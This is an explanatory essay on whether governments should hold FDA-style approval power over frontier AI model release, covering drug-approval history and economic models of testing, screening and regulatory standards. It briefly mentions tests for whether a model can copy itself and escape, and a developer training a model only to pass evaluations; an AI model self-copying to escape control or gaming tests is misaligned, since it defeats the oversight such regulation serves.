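# Approval Regulation and Frontier AI: Should Governments Hold a Veto Over Model Release?

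## What approval regulation is and how drug approval works

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and may not take some later step, usually sale, until a regulator has seen the results and consented. Medicines are the best-known case. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, and dozens of national and regional agencies, including the European Medicines Agency, do the same elsewhere. Since 2016, lawyers, scientists, legislators and the head of at least one AI company have proposed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. The recent proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. Such a regime would give a government a release veto, the legal power to stop a developer from making a model available to anyone outside the company.

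### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation by two powers. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before proceeding to a further activity, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed, in whole or in part.

A veto does little without required tests, and required tests do little without a veto. Governments often restrict entry to a market without asking for evidence about the product, as when they cap the number of taxis. A regulator with a veto but no test results has to rely on the firm's claims. If the law requires tests but gives nobody a veto, the firm can spend as little as it likes on testing and sell the product whatever the results. Carpenter and Ezell add that the regulator's authority over the tests depends on the veto. A drug company follows the agency's rules for running a trial because the agency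 will review the results before deciding whether to approve the drug. The agency also tends to set a higher standard than the company would set for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Political scientists and economists have modelled this effect formally.

American drug law acquired the two powers separately. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but gave it no veto over therapeutic drugs. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed sulfanilamide, an effective antibacterial, with a sweet-tasting liquid so that children would swallow it. The liquid, diethylene glycol, was poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity in animals or people, and over a hundred people died, most of them children, as the lawyer Andrew Tutt recounts in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Congress introduced review before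 sale the next year.

The 1938 law still let companies decide, within broad limits, what testing to do. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in dozens of countries. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month on the job, found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug despite months of pressure from the company. Reports of severe birth defects then arrived from Europe, where the drug harmed thousands of children. Kelsey's veto blocked only the drug's sale. According to Tutt, the manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses in the United States, because the law let doctors try new drugs on patients without FDA oversight as long as they called it an experiment. A handful of American children suffered the defects. The Kefauver-Harris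 Amendments of 1962 closed much of that gap. They required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug is effective as well as safe, and they added safeguards for the trials themselves.

### Neighbouring forms of regulation

Several other instruments resemble approval regulation and often operate beside it. In occupational licensing, a regulator examines a person. A state medical board, for example, licenses a doctor but does not then review each treatment the doctor gives. In registration, a firm only notifies the government that it or its product exists. American food factories must register with the FDA, but registration does not mean the FDA has approved them.

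Under self-certified conformity, a firm checks its own product against published requirements and declares that it complies. The European Union's AI Act relies on this approach for most uses it classes as high-risk. Authorities may inspect the product later, but the firm does not need their consent to sell it. A disclosure duty only requires a firm to provide information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but did not make release depend on those results.

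Liability applies after harm has occurred. At a May 2023 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), Senator Lindsey Graham said that someone who buys a ladder that fails can sue its maker, whereas nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence. The word "licence" causes some confusion in the AI debate because speakers use it for both permission to operate in the industry and approval of a particular model. Only a licence that depends on test results is approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it.

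### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies a potential drug in the laboratory and then in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application, which includes animal study and toxicity data, according to the FDA's public guide to clinical research, *Step 3*. The regulator can then judge whether a first human dose is defensible, but it still has little evidence about whether the drug will work.

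Human trials normally have three phases, which generally run in sequence, although the current federal text, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, allows them to overlap. In Phase 1, researchers closely monitor patients or healthy volunteers to learn, among other things, how the body metabolises the drug and "the side effects associated with increasing doses" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). Phase 1 may also show early signs of benefit, and it should give the company enough information to design a sound Phase 2.

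Phase 2 tests whether the drug helps the people it is meant to treat. Hundreds of patients take part, and researchers compare them with others who receive a placebo or an existing drug, according to a Florida Department of Health factsheet. Phase 3 is larger and longer, with 300 to 3,000 participants according to the FDA, and provides most of the safety data. Only about 25 to 30 per cent of drugs move on from Phase 3.

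The regulator is involved throughout the trials. In Phase 1, its review focuses on the trial's safety. In Phases 2 and 3, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it also assesses the studies' scientific quality and whether they are likely to produce data good enough for a marketing decision. The FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* discuss a "clinical hold", which lets the agency stop a Phase 2 or 3 trial whose plan is clearly unfit for its stated objectives. The veto therefore covers experiments as well as sale, closing the gap in oversight of experiments that thalidomide had exposed.

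The company then assembles everything, including manufacturing data, into a new drug application, which Carpenter and Ezell call massive. FDA reviewers decide whether the evidence of safety and effectiveness justifies selling the drug for a stated use. In some fields, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on the basis of surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as tumour growth that stand in for survival or illness and are available sooner.

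Trials can miss rare side effects, so the FDA continues to monitor drugs after approving them. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has roughly a 74 per cent chance of not appearing among 3,000 people who take the drug. The FDA collects reports of adverse events, asks for further studies (Phase 4), changes labels and can take a drug off the market. This oversight is weaker than the review before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

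### The stages of a frontier model

A frontier model also passes through stages, though no statute fixed them and companies vary the order.

| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest stage for a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, at great computing cost | Discovery of the molecule |
| Post-training | Trains it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse harmful requests | Laboratory refinement |
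| Evaluation | Runs structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold | Animal studies and human trials |
| Internal deployment | Lets its own staff use the model, for instance to write code | No close match |
| Limited release | Gives access to selected testers or customers | Late trials, loosely |
| General release | Offers the model to the public, through its own servers or by publishing the trained parameters | Sale |

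The analogy between drug approval and AI development is weakest in the middle stages. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before the first human dose, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its staff can use a new model. Model evaluation is also not a separate phase with an agreed end. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate hearing that his company spent well over six months testing GPT-4 between the end of training and release. He said OpenAI used the time partly to decide what standards the model should meet, whereas a drug company does not choose the standard for approval.

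Unlike an approved drug molecule, an AI product also keeps changing after release. At the same hearing, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had added plugins to ChatGPT a month after releasing GPT-4, and that outsiders soon built Auto-GPT, a program that could access the internet directly and write code. If a model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public, anyone can alter the model itself, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

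### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A regulator with a veto can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful approval lets a harmful product onto the market, as would have happened if Kelsey had approved thalidomide. Wrongful refusal keeps a beneficial product off the market. Delay is a milder form of wrongful refusal, since patients go without the product in the meantime. For a frontier model, wrongful approval might put a capable hacking tool in the hands of criminals, and wrongful refusal might deny the same tool to the people who repair software.

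Suppose that, after reading the evidence, the regulator puts the probability that a product is harmful at *p*. Let *H* be the loss from approving a harmful product and *B* the loss from refusing a beneficial one. The expected loss is *p* × *H* from approval and (1 − *p*) × *B* from refusal, so approval is better only when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the loss from wrongful approval is nine times the loss from wrongful refusal, the regulator should approve the product only if the chance of harm is under one in ten. A stricter threshold reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time and money. Using this rule requires an estimate of *p*, and Carpenter and Ezell treat it as an open question whether anyone can supply one for frontier AI.

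Officials feel more pressure to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid blocking a useful one, because the victims of a bad approval can be identified and get press coverage, while most people who would have benefited from a drug that never arrived don't know it. Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, concedes that regulators have little incentive to take risks, and she counts their falling tolerance for risk among the main causes of costlier drug development. She notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. That figure doesn't separate the effect of regulation from other causes, such as companies' tendency to find the easier drugs first.

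### How the analogy reached AI

*An FDA For Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016), a guest post on the law blog Balkinization, began with a Google self-driving car that had struck a bus in California three weeks earlier. Google's engineers were unsure how much the car was to blame. Tutt's longer article the following year built the legal case on that kind of uncertainty. It argued that buyers cannot easily judge a complex algorithm, that courts will struggle to trace a harm to it and to assign responsibility among coders, data sellers and users, and that some algorithms can do grave damage before lawsuits or lost reputation correct them.

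Tutt wanted a federal agency with mostly mild powers, and reserved approval before sale for the most opaque and dangerous algorithms. One of his sample standards would require 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he based on American roads in 2012. The agency could also approve an algorithm for one use only, such as cruise control on highways. These examples assume that the algorithm has a known job and a human record to compare it with, and both are harder to define for a general-purpose model.

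The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for specific rules. Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also called for independent audits and for tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild. Marcus asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment" and for a monitoring agency that could recall products. He later added that a developer should have to show why the benefits outweigh the harms. Altman's tests would set limits on dangerous capabilities but would not weigh a model's benefits against its harms.

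Montgomery disagreed with both on the need for a new agency. She said IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators, though she conceded under questioning that some tools might need a licence. Senator Richard Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, Altman replied that he wanted one for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time, rather than for what models could do in 2023.

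## How a veto makes firms produce evidence

Political scientists and economists model product approval as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm, which knows more about its product than the regulator does, decides whether to pay for a test and whether to apply for approval. The regulator then looks at the result and decides whether to approve the product. In the simplest version, approval earns the firm the same amount whether the product is good or bad, so the firm's only reason to test is to persuade the regulator. If the firm could sell without approval, it would skip the test, unless it feared lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

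A veto therefore gives the firm a reason to test. Economists and lawyers call this information forcing, because the rule makes a party who holds information, or could produce it, better off by revealing it. The veto may also discourage some firms from applying, because a firm that suspects its product is bad may decide that the test isn't worth paying for. The products that reach the regulator are then better on average than all the products that exist. This effect is called screening.

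### A worked example

Suppose a good product passes the test with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The test costs the firm 30, and approval earns it 100. Each firm knows whether its product is good, and the regulator approves whatever passes. A firm with a good product expects to make 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60, so it takes the test. A firm with a bad product expects 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, so it doesn't. Every product the regulator approves is therefore good, even though a fifth of the bad ones would have passed.

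Now suppose that approval earns 1,000 and nothing else changes, including the accuracy of the test. A firm with a bad product expects to make 0.2 × 1,000 − 30 = 170, so it applies too. If there are 100 good products and 100 bad ones, 90 good and 20 bad products pass. About 82 per cent of approved products are good, and the rest are wrongful approvals.

Let *f* be the chance that a bad product passes the test, *C* the cost of the test and *R* the profit from approval before subtracting that cost. A firm with a bad product won't seek approval when *f* × *R* is less than *C*, so *f* must be below *C* / *R* to deter it. If the test costs 30 and approval earns 100, the limit is 30 per cent, and a test that passes 20 per cent of bad products is strict enough to deter the firm. If approval earns 1,000, the limit falls to 3 per cent. *R* should include only the profit that depends on the regulator's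 consent, which excludes profit from sales the firm could still make in another country after a refusal.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov derived this rule in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016). He showed that a regulator can deter every firm whose product it would not want if it commits in advance to a test with the right false-positive rate, which is the cost of the trial divided by the firm's benefit from approval. He put that ratio at around 15 per cent for an average Phase III drug trial. The conventional false-positive rate of 5 per cent is therefore, by his estimate, strict enough to deter the maker of an ineffective drug of average value.

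In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan, Michael Sklar and Jake Soloff study how a regulator should set its statistical rules when companies respond to them. They warn that a lower standard of evidence encourages trials of drugs that are less likely to work. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to get $5 million back, so it loses money by running the trial. Some drugs are worth far more than the average, and if approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects $50 million back and comes out $40 million ahead. A 5 per cent test deters such a company only while approval is worth less than twenty times the cost of the trial.

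### Very large profits

The developer of a frontier model may hope to earn billions from releasing it, while evaluations cost comparatively little. If the evaluations cost $10 million and release earned $10 billion, applying would be worthwhile whenever the chance of approval was above 0.1 per cent. A dangerous model would have to fail 999 times in 1,000 to deter its developer from applying. That is a demanding requirement for any test, so the regulator should assume that developers of dangerous models will apply too.

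When approval earns 1,000 in the worked example, the veto still blocks four bad products out of five, and good products make up 82 per cent of those on sale, compared with half of those that exist. Firms also still have to produce the evidence. But the regulator can no longer infer anything from a firm's willingness to apply, and has to rely entirely on the test results.

The regulator could make the test harder to pass. Suppose a stricter pass mark cuts a bad product's chance of passing to 2 per cent and a good product's to 60 per cent. A firm with a bad product expects to lose 10 and stays out, while a firm with a good one expects to make 570 and still applies. Again, all approved products are good, but the regulator wrongly refuses 40 per cent of the good ones. It could instead make the test more expensive. At the original accuracy, any cost above 200 would deter the bad firm, and the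 good firm could still expect a profit of up to 700. But good firms would be paying more to prove the same thing, unless the extra money bought better evidence.

Screening also requires firms to know something about their products before testing them. If half of all products are good but no firm knows whether its own is, each firm expects to pass 55 per cent of the time. Even when approval earns the lower profit of 100, every firm expects to make 25 and applies, so only 82 per cent of approved products are good. A developer that has just finished training a model is in roughly this position, because it doesn't yet know what the model can do.

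### Testing in rounds

After each trial, a drug company can apply for approval, continue testing or give up. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models these choices as a game. Neither the firm nor the regulator is certain how good the product is. The firm has a private first estimate, which is either high or low, and the regulator knows only what proportion of firms have a high one. Both want good products on the market, but the regulator requires a higher quality than the firm does.

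The firm can run up to two tests, one after the other. Each ends in a success or a failure that everyone can see. Before each test, the firm may instead apply for approval or withdraw, and after two tests it must do one or the other. Each test costs money, and so does applying. If the firm applies, the regulator reviews the record and approves or refuses.

In an example that fits the model's formulas, a product is strong if the firm's private estimate of it is high and weak if the estimate is low. A strong product has an expected quality of 0.43, a weak one has 0.29, and the regulator requires 0.44, so neither is acceptable without testing. One success raises the estimate to 0.50 for a strong product, which is enough, but only to 0.375 for a weak one. A weak product needs two successes to get just past 0.44.

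The regulator will approve any product with two successes and refuse any product with none. A single success at the first attempt is harder to judge, because the regulator can't tell whether the product is strong or weak. If half of all products are strong, those that succeed at the first attempt have an average quality of 0.45, and the regulator approves all of them, including the weak ones. If only three in ten are strong, their average quality is 0.42 and the regulator can't approve them all.

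In that case, if an application costs sufficiently more than a test, the model has an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) where the regulator approves some of these applications at random and refuses the rest. The regulator sets the odds of approval so that a firm with a weak product does equally well by applying now or testing again. Enough of these firms test again to raise the average quality of early applicants to exactly 0.44. Whatever the costs, there is also a second equilibrium in which nobody applies after one test, so even strong products are delayed.

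The veto therefore lets the regulator pick acceptable products from a population it would otherwise have refused entirely. But Carpenter and Ting find that the average approved product often only just meets the standard. The regulator can discourage firms with the worst products from applying, but can't reliably separate products just above the standard from those just below it. Firms with strong products often spend the least on testing, because they can apply after their first success, so a long record of testing may be a sign of a weaker product. In many other economic models, a firm proves its quality by spending more than its rivals.

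The cost of testing affects how often the regulator wrongly approves a product, and the direction of the effect depends on how long the firm has tested. When tests are expensive, a regulator may suspect that a firm applying early is trying to avoid a second test that its product might fail, so it refuses more often and makes fewer wrongful approvals. When a firm has paid for a long series of expensive tests, the regulator has more reason to trust it, since a firm with a doubtful product would probably have given up, so it approves more readily and makes more wrongful approvals. Large, experienced companies usually have lower testing costs, so the model predicts that among such companies greater size goes with more wrongful approvals after short development and fewer after long development.

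Carpenter and Ting compared these predictions with the FDA's record using two datasets. The first covered 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985 and measured mistakes by how much the agency later had to add to a drug's label about serious risks. The second covered 1,071 more recent drugs and recorded, among other things, whether a drug was later withdrawn in at least one highly developed country. In both datasets, more experience was associated with fewer apparent mistakes among larger companies' drugs that had long development times. The evidence for short development times was much weaker, and the one statistically significant result came from a sample of 18 drugs.

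Both measures are indirect, as the paper acknowledges, because a label change doesn't prove that the original approval was wrong. Because all of these drugs went through the same approval system, the data can test how the model explains mistakes but can't show how much less companies would have tested without a veto. Of 16,723 drugs in the wider database that had reached human testing, companies had submitted only 2,789 to the FDA, or about one in six. This is consistent with firms filtering their own products, but companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, and the fate of some unsubmitted drugs was still unresolved.

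### A firm that can give up

A regulator can refuse to approve a product but usually can't force a firm to keep testing it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this situation. The firm has no private information, so it and the regulator start with the same estimate of the probability that the product is good and revise it together as results arrive. The firm pays for the research and can stop at any moment. It earns a fixed amount from approval, while the regulator gains if an approved product is good and loses if it is bad.

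The regulator approves if the estimate rises to an upper threshold, and the firm gives up if it falls to a lower one, where the remaining chance of approval no longer justifies the expense. With the nine-to-one losses used earlier, the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting when it is 90 per cent sure the product is good. Henry and Ottaviani ask how the regulator's powers affect the amount of evidence the firm produces.

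Suppose first that the firm can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request. It tests until the estimate reaches 90 per cent, then stops and applies, because further results could only hurt it. Imagine 100 products, half of them good, and research that is quick and almost free. The firms can get all 50 good products approved along with five or six bad ones, the most the regulator will tolerate. If each bad product causes a loss of nine and each good one a gain of one, the losses cancel the gains. The regulator has received a great deal of evidence but is no better off than if it had refused everything. Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement to the early twentieth century, when American companies chose what evidence to offer and doctors decided whether to use the drug.

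A regulator that can turn down an application and wait for more evidence, as the FDA increasingly could after 1938, will demand more than 90 per cent certainty, because it benefits from the extra evidence while the firm pays for it. Firms then test promising products for longer and abandon unpromising ones sooner, because approval requires more evidence. This reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals.

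The regulator and the firm both gain if the regulator announces a standard before research begins and keeps to it. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that the 1962 amendments gave the FDA the ability to do this. The announced standard should still be above 90 per cent, but lower than the one the regulator would set if it decided as it went along. With a slightly lower standard, the regulator's decisions are almost as accurate, and firms continue through disappointing results that would otherwise have made them quit.

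A stronger veto is not always better for society. When research is free and delay does no harm, a regulator that commits to a standard gets complete information and makes no mistakes. When research is expensive enough, the arrangement in which the firm makes one request does better than commitment to a standard. A regulator that ignores the firm's costs and profits asks for so much evidence that firms abandon good products. This comparison gives the firm's profit the same weight as the public's gains and losses, so a reader who gives profit less weight will accept a more demanding regulator.

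Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that takes account of the firm's research costs. When a product would sell at a high price, such a regulator should sometimes announce a tougher standard than it would otherwise apply. This stops firms from spending too much on research with a poor chance of success, which in medicine also uses up patients who could have joined better trials. The cost-to-profit rule also calls for a stricter standard when profits are high, but it does so to deter firms that know their products are bad. If a product looks bad enough at the start, Henry and Ottaviani's regulator should discourage research on it altogether. They compare this to the FDA's power to put human trials on hold. Of 1,410 applications to begin trials in 2013, the agency put 8.9 per cent on hold and eventually let about half of those proceed.

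### Standards that change during testing

Henry and Ottaviani assume that the announced standard stays fixed. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that the best rule depends on the results so far, and that the standard should fall over the course of testing. According to Henry and Ottaviani's description of an earlier draft of McClellan's paper, the regulator holds the standard steady while results are good, and lowers it just enough to keep the firm testing when results become so bad that the firm would otherwise quit.

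Suppose the regulator begins by requiring 96 per cent certainty that a product is good, although the expected benefit of approval equals the expected harm at 90. After a run of poor results, the firm is about to abandon the product. The regulator lowers the requirement to 95 per cent, and lowers it again if results get worse, but never below 90. The firm still has to produce enough good evidence to overcome the bad results. Without the concession, the firm would have stopped testing, and nobody would have found out if the product was good.

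McClellan's rule can change considerably when the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The regulator can then offer a fast track with a low initial standard that jumps if the firm hasn't met it by a deadline. This attracts a firm that is confident in its product, because it expects good results early. A firm with doubts has less reason to accept, since it is more likely to still be testing when the standard goes up. The regulator can therefore infer something about the firm's private beliefs from its choice.

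These rules would be awkward to apply in public, because the regulator would have to announce that it will lower its standard after disappointing results, and then do so while critics accuse it of giving in to the company. Henry and Ottaviani keep to fixed standards partly because they want to compare simple, realistic arrangements. They also find that their main result about expensive research still holds when the standard can move.

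### Hidden tests

Carpenter and Ting assume that everyone sees every test. McClellan's 2017 draft likewise assumes that the firm submits its results "without concealment or distortion". Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that in real drug regulation a company can see parts of its Phase III records that the regulator cannot, but they think the assumption captures much of how the system operates.

The regulator may not need to see each result as it happens. According to Henry and Ottaviani, the outcome is the same if the firm sees the results privately, provided that it can prove whatever it discloses and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. If a firm runs ten tests and discloses seven results, the regulator can assume the worst about the other three, but only if it knows how many tests took place.

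Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft of *Research and the Approval Process* describes earlier work by Henry in which secrecy hurts the firms themselves, because they have to run extra tests to convince the regulator that they aren't hiding anything. Registering trials publicly helps with this problem. Congress created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 1997 and expanded it in 2007 after allegations that Merck had withheld evidence about the side effects of its painkiller Vioxx.

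Hidden tests are most damaging when repeating a test is cheap. In the worked example with a profit of 100, suppose a firm can run the test privately as often as it likes and show the regulator only a pass. If every run costs 30, a firm with a bad product still stays out, because it loses 10 on average each time. But if the first run costs 30, each repeat costs 1, and the results are independent, the bad product passes after five runs on average. The firm spends about 34 and keeps about 66. Software evaluations can be cheap to repeat once built, whereas a new drug trial needs new patients. An AI regulator could run the final tests itself or require developers to record every run.

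A firm might also exaggerate its results. The 2014 draft considers a firm that can report whatever it likes but pays a penalty if the product turns out to be bad, with a larger penalty for a larger exaggeration. The firm always exaggerates, but the regulator understands its incentives well enough to work out the truth. The regulator even benefits, because the expected penalty discourages the firm from continuing to test poor prospects. This benefit may not hold more generally, because firms in the draft spend too long on poor prospects, whereas in the model Henry and Ottaviani published in 2019, the regulator thinks firms give up on them too soon.

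### A regulator that keeps its word

The worked example assumes that the regulator refuses every product that fails the test. If it sometimes approves one, because the company has powerful friends or customers are impatient, the screening may no longer work, and when profits are very large even rare exceptions can defeat it. With a profit of 100, a firm with a bad product still won't apply as long as the regulator approves fewer than one in eight of the products that fail. With a profit of 1,000 and the stricter test, which passes only 2 per cent of bad products, the firm will apply once the regulator approves slightly more than one in a hundred of those that fail.

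A regulator can also break its word by demanding more evidence after a firm has paid for its tests and met the announced standard. The regulator would like to do this because the firm would bear the cost. If firms expect it, they will assume the real standard is higher than the announced one and abandon doubtful products earlier, which the announcement was supposed to prevent.

### What a firm loses by failing

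In the worked example, a failed application costs the firm only the price of the test. When profits are large, an additional loss on failure can restore screening. With a profit of 1,000 and the original test, a bad firm stays out if failing costs it about 213 more. A good firm fails only one time in ten, so it still expects to make about 849. Raising the price of the test by the same amount would also deter the bad firm, but it would cost the good firm ten times as much on average, because it would pay the increase every time.

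For drug companies, much of this loss is future business. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that new drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on a stream of future approvals. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a company's standing with the agency can affect both its chance of approval and how long approval takes, which gives it good reason to protect that standing. Most formal models cover only one product at a time, so they may underestimate how carefully an established company will behave.

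Frontier AI developers release new models often and would also face the same regulator repeatedly. A company close to running out of money has less reason to worry about its next application, and so does one that thinks the current model will decide the competition. Failure may also set an AI developer back less than a drug company. A drug that fails a large trial may have to be abandoned for that use, and changing the molecule means starting again. An AI developer can train the same model a little further and resubmit it within weeks. The regulator then has to find out whether the developer has removed the danger or only trained the model to pass the tests.

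## What approval does for buyers, and what delay costs

The tests a firm runs to satisfy a regulator can also help the product's users. George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why buyers who cannot judge quality may offer less than a good product is worth. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000 and keep them. Buyers then realise that only bad cars remain and offer $4,000. If an inspector rejected enough bad cars that five in six of the rest were good, buyers would pay up to $9,000 and owners of good cars would sell again.

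In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of what they sell. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) considers products whose quality nobody fully knows, including the firm. It argues that a veto can increase the use of good products even if it does little to improve safety, because it makes firms produce information that buyers would otherwise lack.

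The working-paper version, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), sets out the argument in two stages. The first is the game described earlier, with up to two tests, in which the extra testing reduces uncertainty about the quality of the products that reach the market. In the second stage, consumers use one product at a time, learn about it from experience and pay a cost when they abandon it. They move to better products sooner when those products have been through the regulator's tests.

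The consumers in this model are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a certain benefit of 50 as much as an even chance of 0 or 100, so the result doesn't depend on a fear of bad outcomes. For example, suppose a patient's present treatment gives a benefit of 55, and two new drugs are each equally likely to give 80 or 20. Either drug offers 50 on average, so a patient who had to commit to one for years would stay with the old treatment. If published trials show that the first drug gives 80, the patient switches and gains 25. The patient would still gain if the regulator had approved both drugs.

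The model's result is most plausible where a bad choice takes a long time to discover or is hard to undo. A patient who could try each drug for a week would need clinical trials less. Uncertainty might even make a new drug more attractive to that patient, who could keep it if it gave 80 and drop it if it gave 20.

Carpenter and colleagues also predict that testing products makes buyers more sensitive to price, because people who trust the quality of a cheaper alternative have less reason to stay with what they know. They cite work by the economist Marc Law, who found that American states' early food regulation was associated with higher consumption of the regulated foods. Those states often tested food in laboratories but didn't require approval before sale, so the finding supports the general idea about testing more than it supports approval in particular.

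The effect disappears if buyers think the regulator is being fooled or is colluding with the firm. It also requires test results to reach buyers in a form they can use, which the model assumes. In practice, doctors often don't learn of published trials, and advertising competes for their attention. The model also leaves out most of the costs of regulation, so it can show that approval has a benefit but not that the benefit outweighs the costs.

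The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, the trials the FDA requires serve doctors and researchers as well as the agency's own reviewers. In *Dangerous Times* (2018), Kapczynski warned that this source of knowledge was under threat because Congress had urged the FDA to approve drugs on less evidence without giving it significant new tools to obtain data afterwards.

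### The value of waiting

Evidence takes time to gather, and patients go without the drug in the meantime. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats approval as a stopping problem, in which the regulator must decide when to stop learning and take a step that is hard to reverse.

A simplified example shows why the regulator might wait even when approval already looks worthwhile. Suppose a drug would bring a benefit of 100 and cause harm of either 40 or 140, with equal probability. The expected harm is 90, so approving now yields an expected gain of 10. If the regulator waits a year, it will learn which figure is right and approve the drug only if the harm is 40, for a gain of 60. There is an even chance of that outcome, and a year's delay reduces its value by a tenth, so waiting yields an expected gain of 27.

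If a regulator could approve a drug now and fully undo the decision later, it would have no reason to wait. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but Carpenter argues that withdrawal doesn't restore the agency's reputation, because people conclude that it should never have approved the drug. He therefore models approval as irreversible.

In the full model, evidence about harm arrives continuously. The number of people harmed during a review depends on the drug's true danger and on chance, and the regulator uses this number to update its initial estimate of the danger. If *s* is the variance of danger across drugs and *σ*² measures the random variation in the evidence, the regulator's remaining uncertainty after *t* years is 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²). Each further month of review therefore reduces uncertainty by less than the month before. With *s* and *σ*² both equal to 4, uncertainty falls from 4 to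 2 in the first year but takes another two years to reach 1.

In this model, approval brings a one-off benefit, *A*, while the drug causes harm every year. If the regulator discounts future harm at a rate *δ*, approval breaks even when the yearly harm equals *δ* × *A*. With a benefit of 100 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is 10 a year. At first the regulator approves only if it estimates the harm at well below 10, but the threshold rises towards 10 as there is less left to learn. Very quick approvals are rare, and some drugs never meet the threshold, so the regulator in effect refuses them without formally rejecting them.

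### Advantages without capture

Studies of the FDA have found that larger and more experienced companies get their drugs approved faster. One explanation is capture, in which an industry, or its most powerful firms, gains control of the regulator and uses it against competitors. The economist George Stigler argued that a law's real purpose should be inferred from who benefits. Carpenter shows that this inference can be wrong, because a regulator with no favourites would also give established firms an advantage.

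Firms the regulator knows well have an advantage because their drugs can be approved sooner. In the example above, suppose the regulator knows the firm well enough to narrow the drug's total harm to either 85 or 95. The expected harm is still 90, but the drug is worth approving in either case, so the regulator has no reason to wait and approves it at once. It would also immediately approve a drug that will cause harm of 90 or 94 from a familiar firm with a slightly worse record. A newcomer's drug with a lower expected harm would have to wait the full year. The advantage is strongest in short reviews, because in a long one the evidence about the drug itself matters more than the firm's history.

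The first drug for a disease also has an advantage in review time. Carpenter assumes that patients press for approval mainly when they have no treatment, and largely stop once they have one that works for them. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 40 per cent of those still untreated. The first drug cures 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400. Each approval therefore brings the regulator a smaller political benefit than the last, so each drug gets a slower review. Ignoring drugs still in development, a second drug would have to cure two-thirds of the remaining patients to be reviewed as quickly as the first. A second drug that cured 60 per cent of them would be better than the first but would still take longer to approve.

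Large companies are often the first to develop drugs for a new disease because they can afford to, and they can survive a delay that might ruin a small company. Lobbying may enlarge these advantages, so the model doesn't rule out capture. A later paper by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and five co-authors, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), lists capture and consumer pressure as possible reasons for favouring early entrants.

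The two explanations lead to some different predictions. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink or vanish among firms that have submitted similar numbers of drugs. Early entrants should gain most in diseases with well-organised patients if the cause is pressure from those patients. The evidence available in 2004 was suggestive at best. A study by the political economist Mary Olson of drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 found shorter reviews for firms with more employees, more research spending and more applications, but these characteristics tend to go together.

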